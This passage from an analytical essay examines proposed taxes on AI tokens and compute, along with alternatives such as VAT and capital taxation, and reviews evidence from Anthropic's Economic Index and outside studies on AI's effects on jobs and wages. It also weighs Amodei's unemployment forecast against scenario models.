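| 3% | $97 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 12% | $88 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 50% | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 90% | $10 billion | $9 billion |

Raising the token tax rate, up to 50%, both slows AI and brings in more money, much as tobacco taxes reduce smoking and raise revenue. Above 50%, a higher rate slows AI further but raises less money. Gordon and Patel are still right that a government can't maximize both, and that lost AI use also means lost productivity.

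Low revenue from the tax is also less of a problem if the tax persuades companies to keep their staff, because the government still collects those workers' income tax and doesn't have to pay them benefits. This works only if the tax discourages the uses of AI that replace staff, and it may discourage other uses instead. The AI Daily Brief argues that companies already restrict AI to uses with a known return, such as cheaper customer support, and neglect experiments that might lead to new products. A token tax would push them further in that direction. Using AI for customer support tends to replace staff, so the tax might fail to protect those jobs and also stop experiments that could have created new ones.

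At 3%, the effect on adoption would be small either way.

### Foreign and self-hosted models

Friedman argues that a tax on American providers amounts to a subsidy for foreign ones. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, made a similar objection to Cuban's plan. They are right about a tax that applies only to American AI companies, since a customer could avoid it by switching to a Chinese provider. The point-of-sale tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would prevent this.

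Many countries already collect VAT on foreign digital services, and when the customer is a business, they usually make the customer declare the tax. Businesses can normally claim this VAT back, so they have little reason to hide the purchase, but they would have a reason to hide token purchases if a token tax came without a credit.

Companies could still avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own computers, but at 3% few would switch. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI would save $30,000, much less than the salary of an engineer to run the system. One that spends $100 million would save $3 million, so the largest customers would leave first and smaller ones would keep paying. A low tax could still work if some customers left, but the risk of losing more limits how far a government could raise the rate to fund something like Casar's jobs programme.

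### Which objections apply only to compute taxes

Albrecht, the chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, and Adam Michel of the libertarian Cato Institute were writing mainly about taxes on chips, data centres and processing power. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026) mentions tokens only in passing. Some of their arguments don't apply to a tax on the use of models.

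Both argue that a tax on capital discourages investment and lowers wages, because workers have fewer and worse tools. A compute tax is a tax on capital. A tax on model use would reduce investment in chips only indirectly, to the extent that it reduced demand or AI companies couldn't pass it on to customers. Albrecht also expects a compute tax to push model training to Canada or the Gulf states, but a tax on purchases by American customers would give companies no reason to move it. A legislature taxing compute would also have to decide whether to count a chip that renders a video game or a phone that corrects spelling. A tax on AI revenue wouldn't require classifying hardware, though it would require defining an AI service, which is also difficult.

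Their argument about inputs does apply to Amodei's tax, for the business customers it covers. Their complaint about revenue also applies. Michel cites a projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year and notes that even a 100% tax on it would not cover the federal deficit. The revenue Amodei would tax is far smaller than that $1.4 trillion.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *compute tax* (2026) accepts that a compute tax is costly but replies that Albrecht assumes normal times. If ordinary taxes were already raising nearly as much as they could and the government still faced a debt spiral, a bad tax might be better than none. That could justify a token tax too, but the United States, which has no VAT, is far from the limit of what its other taxes could raise.

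### Using existing taxes instead

Holtz-Eakin sees no need for a new tax, because AI produces income that people spend, and governments know how to tax income and spending. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours broad taxes with low rates, agrees. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, names Amodei among those proposing taxes on AI and compares these taxes to a 19th-century tax designed to slow down railways. He would introduce a VAT and let companies deduct all their labour and capital costs before paying corporate tax, so that corporate tax applied only to unusually high profits.

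The critics are clearly right about revenue. American households spend about $21 trillion a year. A 1% VAT on half of that would raise about $105 billion, 30 times as much as a 3% tax on the current revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gordon and Patel would rather tax capital income. They cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner of how AI might affect federal debt. Official projections show that debt rising from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. In the study's scenarios, AI would reduce the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points. The largest reduction comes in the scenario where workers lose jobs and the gains go to the wealthy, even though the government taxes those gains lightly. If it taxed them at ordinary rates, debt would fall below today's level. A narrow AI tax could not reduce debt by nearly as much, and Gordon and Patel worry that it would create a "fiscal illusion"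 that Congress had solved the problem.

Shifting taxes from wages to consumption would also help workers directly. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, calculates the effect if labour's share of income fell to 45%. For each dollar of tax moved from labour to consumption, workers would save $1 and pay back about 45 cents when they spend, so they would gain 55 cents. A shift worth 5% of GDP would leave workers better off by 2.75% of GDP without raising total tax. It would do little for people without wages, and Tabarrok accepts that the unemployed would still need payments.

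Michel also challenges Gates's argument about payroll tax. Economists generally assume that workers bear most of the tax through lower pay. If so, the tax adds little to the cost of hiring, and Gates's argument is much weaker. The argument is stronger for minimum-wage workers, whose pay can't legally fall to offset the tax.

Supporters of a token tax have two good replies. The first is that existing taxes on profits work badly. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that corporate income tax has failed for large multinationals. Ramzanali cites estimates that Alphabet paid an effective federal rate of 7.9%, Meta 3.6%, Microsoft 2.4% and Amazon 1.4%, against an official rate of 21%. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because companies that immediately write off data centres pay less tax now and more later.

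The other reply is that a token tax might pass where better taxes would not, and so raise more money. A VAT would be unpopular, and Holtz-Eakin himself says Congress won't raise capital gains tax. But Congress has not passed a token tax either, and if it were ready to tax AI's gains seriously, it could raise far more by other means. The best remaining argument for a separate tax is Casar's, that it would tie revenue to AI use. When asked why he didn't simply raise corporate tax, he replied that profits may have nothing to do with AI, according to TaxProf Blog.

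### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood take a middle position. They think AI may eventually justify new taxes, but that the right tax depends on how much AI has changed the economy.

Today, they would rely on taxes on wages and on broad consumption taxes that treat most goods alike. In stage 1, when labour's share of income falls but people are still the main consumers, consumption taxes would take over from taxes on wages. A constant consumption tax of 25% is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. People who live off their capital therefore pay it too, but it doesn't discourage saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or later.

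A token tax fits this stage if it applies only to final users. Albrecht objects that such a tax is just a VAT on consumer AI. That is nearly true, but Korinek and Lockwood give a reason for a separate rate. The main argument for taxing all goods alike depends on the need to avoid discouraging work. As work matters less, a government can reasonably tax things more heavily if they are easy to monitor, and digital services are easier to monitor than goods sold on a black market.

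In stage 2, AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for their own purposes. They might run companies and reinvest almost everything, so people would consume little and a consumption tax would raise little. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If AI-owned capital grew from $100 trillion to $120 trillion in a year, the tax would take $4.8 trillion and leave $115.2 trillion. Under other assumptions, the best rate rises to about 11%, because people would be so much richer later that it makes sense to take more now.

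| | Main source of revenue | Token tax | Compute tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Wages and broad consumption | No special role | No |
| Stage 1: labour's share falls | Consumption | Yes, for final users only | Only if consumption taxes fall short |
| Stage 2: AI systems absorb most resources | Capital owned by AI systems | Minor | Yes |

Korinek held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when the work appeared in January 2026. The published article stated that the company had no input into the analysis and no right to review it. Anthropic has since announced that he was joining its economic research team, on leave from the University of Virginia. An exemption for business use would benefit Anthropic, but the case for it goes back to Diamond and Mirrlees. Albrecht makes the same case against taxing inputs.

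As it stands, Amodei's suggestion doesn't fit either stage. In stage 1 it would tax business customers whom Korinek and Lockwood would exempt. In stage 2 it would miss an AI company that used its models to expand its own operations.

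## Whether AI is displacing workers, and what Anthropic's research shows

AI has not caused a general rise in American unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports a rate of 4.4% in December 2025, and Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports 4.0% in November 2026. The signs of harm are narrower, mainly in the hiring of people in their early twenties and perhaps in the pay of low earners.

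The November unemployment rate makes the labour market look healthier than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. If that million had all kept looking for work without success, the rate would be about 4.6%. The true effect is probably smaller, since retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics took the same report as a sign of full employment, with too few people left to hire. But hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, and wages don't usually lag behind prices when workers are scarce.

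### The Anthropic Economic Index

National statistics don't record who uses AI or for what. Anthropic has tried to fill that gap since February 2025 with the Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude. Software takes a sample of conversations and matches each one to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. It then classifies how the person and the model divided the work.

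Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends the result back for changes. In augmentation, the user learns something, works through the task with Claude or asks for feedback.

Amodei based his forecast on the expectation that AI use would shift from augmenting work to automating it. That shift has been small in ordinary chats. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues classified 43% of use as automation in the first report, which covered more than four million conversations. The figure had risen to about 50% by September 2025, but in January 2026 Anthropic reported that augmentation was again slightly more common.

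Many businesses connect Claude to their own software through an API, an interface for programs rather than people, and Anthropic classified 77% of that use as automation in September 2025. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, also delegate more than chat users do. In the June 2026 data, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. So people have handed over more work mainly by switching products, which the chat figures alone would not reflect.

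Claude use has also spread to more kinds of work. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, although coding still accounted for 35%, according to The Decoder.

A result from June bears on the objection that tokens are a poor measure of value. Work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. On average, a fixed tax per token would therefore fall more heavily on high-value work. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

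The Index can't show whether anyone has lost a job. Its measure of automation includes both a manager having Claude rewrite an email and a company replacing its translation department with Claude, and Anthropic usually doesn't know the user's occupation. Claude's users also don't resemble the workforce. Anthropic linked the usage of about 9,700 of them to a survey, and 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Only 12% were women. Among all the surveyed users, 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. More than a third gave a junior colleague a greater than 60% chance of losing theirs.

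### Studies of jobs and pay

Economists have to combine data like these with employment records to find out whether AI use reduces employment. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) gives each occupation an "observed exposure" score, which is the share of working time that goes to tasks for which people already use Claude substantially at work. Time on tasks that Claude assists with rather than automates counts half. An occupation that spends 40% of its time on tasks Claude automates and 20% on tasks it assists with would score 50%. The average score is 22% in office, sales, management and professional occupations and 1% in all others.

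They then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers who had no exposure, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found no systematic increase in unemployment in the exposed group. The comparison would reveal a large shock, such as a doubling of that group's unemployment from 3% to 6%, but could miss a small one.

It could also miss people looking for their first job in a field, because official surveys assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who can't find a first programming job, for example, doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore looked at hiring as well. They found that workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant.

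Payroll records give a clearer picture of the same age group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work, even after allowing for shocks to particular companies. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the data to June and put the gap at 19%. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread displacement across the economy.

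The 19% gap compares employment with that of young people in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these jobs disappeared. If employment in the less exposed group had risen from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed group would have fallen from 100 to 89. AI may not be the only cause. Technology companies overhired during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Controlling for company-wide shocks doesn't remove the effect of a slump that hits programmers harder than their colleagues. But that explanation has weakened, because the gap was still widening in mid-2026.

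Employers can also respond through pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, covers 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It uses Index data to identify highly exposed occupations and compares the change in their wages after 2023 with the change in other occupations. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that wages in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

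They found a 6.7% decline in "real wage growth" in the exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. The wording is ambiguous, but they appear to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been. Their estimate of $28 billion in lost pay a year among 5.8 million workers comes to about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary.

The losses were concentrated at the bottom of the pay scale: 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, with no significant effect for top earners. Low-paid workers received unusually large raises after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could look like an effect of AI. The result needs confirmation from other data before anyone bases a tax on it.

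Changes at Anthropic may be an early sign of what other heavy users of AI will do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Output per person rose, and people became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. Anthropic is an unusual employer because it is a well-funded AI company, but its shift away from junior staff matches the payroll data.

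### The forecast so far

Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years runs to May 2030. The first year passed without the predicted rise. Reaching 10% would take roughly 10 million more unemployed people, an increase of about 250,000 a month from now until May 2030. That could still happen in time, since unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the financial crisis.

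His other prediction, the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, has a little more support, since the payroll gap for young workers is moving in the direction he predicted. If the gap kept growing by six percentage points a year, it would reach about 43% by mid-2030. But the 13% and 19% figures behind that calculation may not be strictly comparable, and a gap relative to other young workers isn't the same as jobs eliminated.

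Amodei has changed his emphasis more than once. In May 2026 he argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will concentrate on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). He appealed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal. But tenfold productivity preserves every job only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy three times as much, 70% of the jobs disappear. In June Amodei returned to his earlier warning and said lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

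McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, published an essay in July that seemed to contradict Amodei. McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was about one vacancy for every unemployed person, and newer data still showed no rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI relative to other workers. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation in O*NET includes tasks that Claude does not handle, and complex work still needs people who can direct AI and catch its mistakes. He acknowledged that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened.

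"I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," McCrory wrote, at least not because of AI. Lichtenberg concluded that the data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original forecast. They do undermine a rapid version of it, but McCrory's prediction ends in July 2027, almost three years before Amodei's, so both could turn out to be right. McCrory also accepted that AI able to automate innovation could change the outlook.

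Others in the industry rejected the forecast from the start. In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said his company had no evidence that employers were replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Both companies sell AI products and have reason to reassure the public. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who doesn't sell AI products, expects AI to add only a little to economic output.

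### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's economists have since worked out what would have to happen for unemployment to reach 10%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides workers into those in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, and everyone else. About 62% of workers are in cognitive occupations, and only they are directly exposed to AI.

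The central quantity is the share of all tasks that people or companies do with AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the share of tasks that AI could affect by the share of those tasks for which it is used. In mid-2026 they put these shares at 14% and 10%, which gives 1.4% of all tasks. Each scenario assumes a different path to 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
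| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Actual use on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive jobs, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
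| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range. It requires AI's share of tasks to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years and assumes that AI creates no new work for people in cognitive jobs. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's guide to the model, says the scenario would probably also require AI systems that improve themselves. The lost cognitive jobs equal about 13% of all employment, but unemployment rises by only eight percentage points because other occupations hire some of the displaced workers, even though changing occupation is much harder than in normal times.

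The unemployment figure depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. With very rigid wages, 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed in the extreme scenario. If wages adjusted freely, only 2.6% would be, but cognitive workers' pay would fall by more than 42%. This is a weakness in any policy that relies on the unemployment rate, including the main trigger in Anthropic's framework and the rising tax rates in H.R. 10044, because millions of people could become much poorer without setting it off. If Edlich and Slok are right about pay, this is already happening in a mild form.

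A 3% token tax could also do little in the extreme scenario, the situation that Amodei had in mind. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its level without AI would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, or $4 trillion a year in an economy of $44 trillion. A 3% tax would raise that much only if taxable AI revenue were $133 trillion, three times GDP. Capital income would be about $24 trillion, so a tax that took an additional sixth of it would be enough.

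Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of 4.6%. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

The model leaves out recessions, government responses, rapid progress in robotics, and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so put others out of work. The economists who reviewed an early draft disagreed about its range of scenarios. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated effects already visible, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

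Today's figures can't show which scenario is right, because the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. The model produces low unemployment for November 2026 in all of them.

### Who pays for the research

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a large stake in the answer. The company set up the Economic Futures Program in June 2025 to give grants to outside researchers, hold policy symposia and collect data on AI's economic effects, and later added $10 million to expand it. It also has an Economic Advisory Council of outside economists. In June 2026, alongside the framework, Anthropic pledged $350 million, Gizmodo reported, with $200 million for a research fund and $150 million for a fellowship. A 3% tax on all of Anthropic's revenue would have cost the company more than the whole pledge in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

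The programme's clearest product so far is the policy list of October 2025. Abigail Ball of American Compass, for example, presented its training grant at the Washington symposium. Research funded by the much larger sums pledged in June will take longer to appear.

Anthropic has conflicting interests in this research. Dramatic results advertise its technology, as Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) pointed out, but findings that AI isn't eliminating jobs weaken the case for taxing or restricting it. McCrory published results that were in tension with his chief executive's warnings, which suggests some freedom inside the company. It's weaker evidence of independence from the company's commercial interests, since reassuring results also suit a business preparing to sell shares.

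The best check on Anthropic's research is evidence that Anthropic doesn't control. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP's payroll records and, like Massenkoff and McCrory, found no general displacement but a problem among young workers. That agreement makes both findings more credible. Edlich and Slok provide a weaker check because they used Anthropic's measure of AI exposure.

Outsiders can also catch errors when the data are public. Massenkoff and McCrory tested their exposure scores against a government survey, so other economists can repeat the comparison. Anthropic corrected the paper three days after publication because one chart swapped the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups' hiring rates, according to TechInformed. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the classification of private Claude conversations this way.

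The new money creates a subtler problem because it gives Anthropic influence over research. Anthropic says it will use its scenario model to help decide which policies to propose and which research to fund on helping displaced workers. Grant recipients may be free to publish any result, but Anthropic still has a large say in which questions get studied. Economists who hope for a share of $200 million also have a reason not to offend the company, even if it never asks them for anything.
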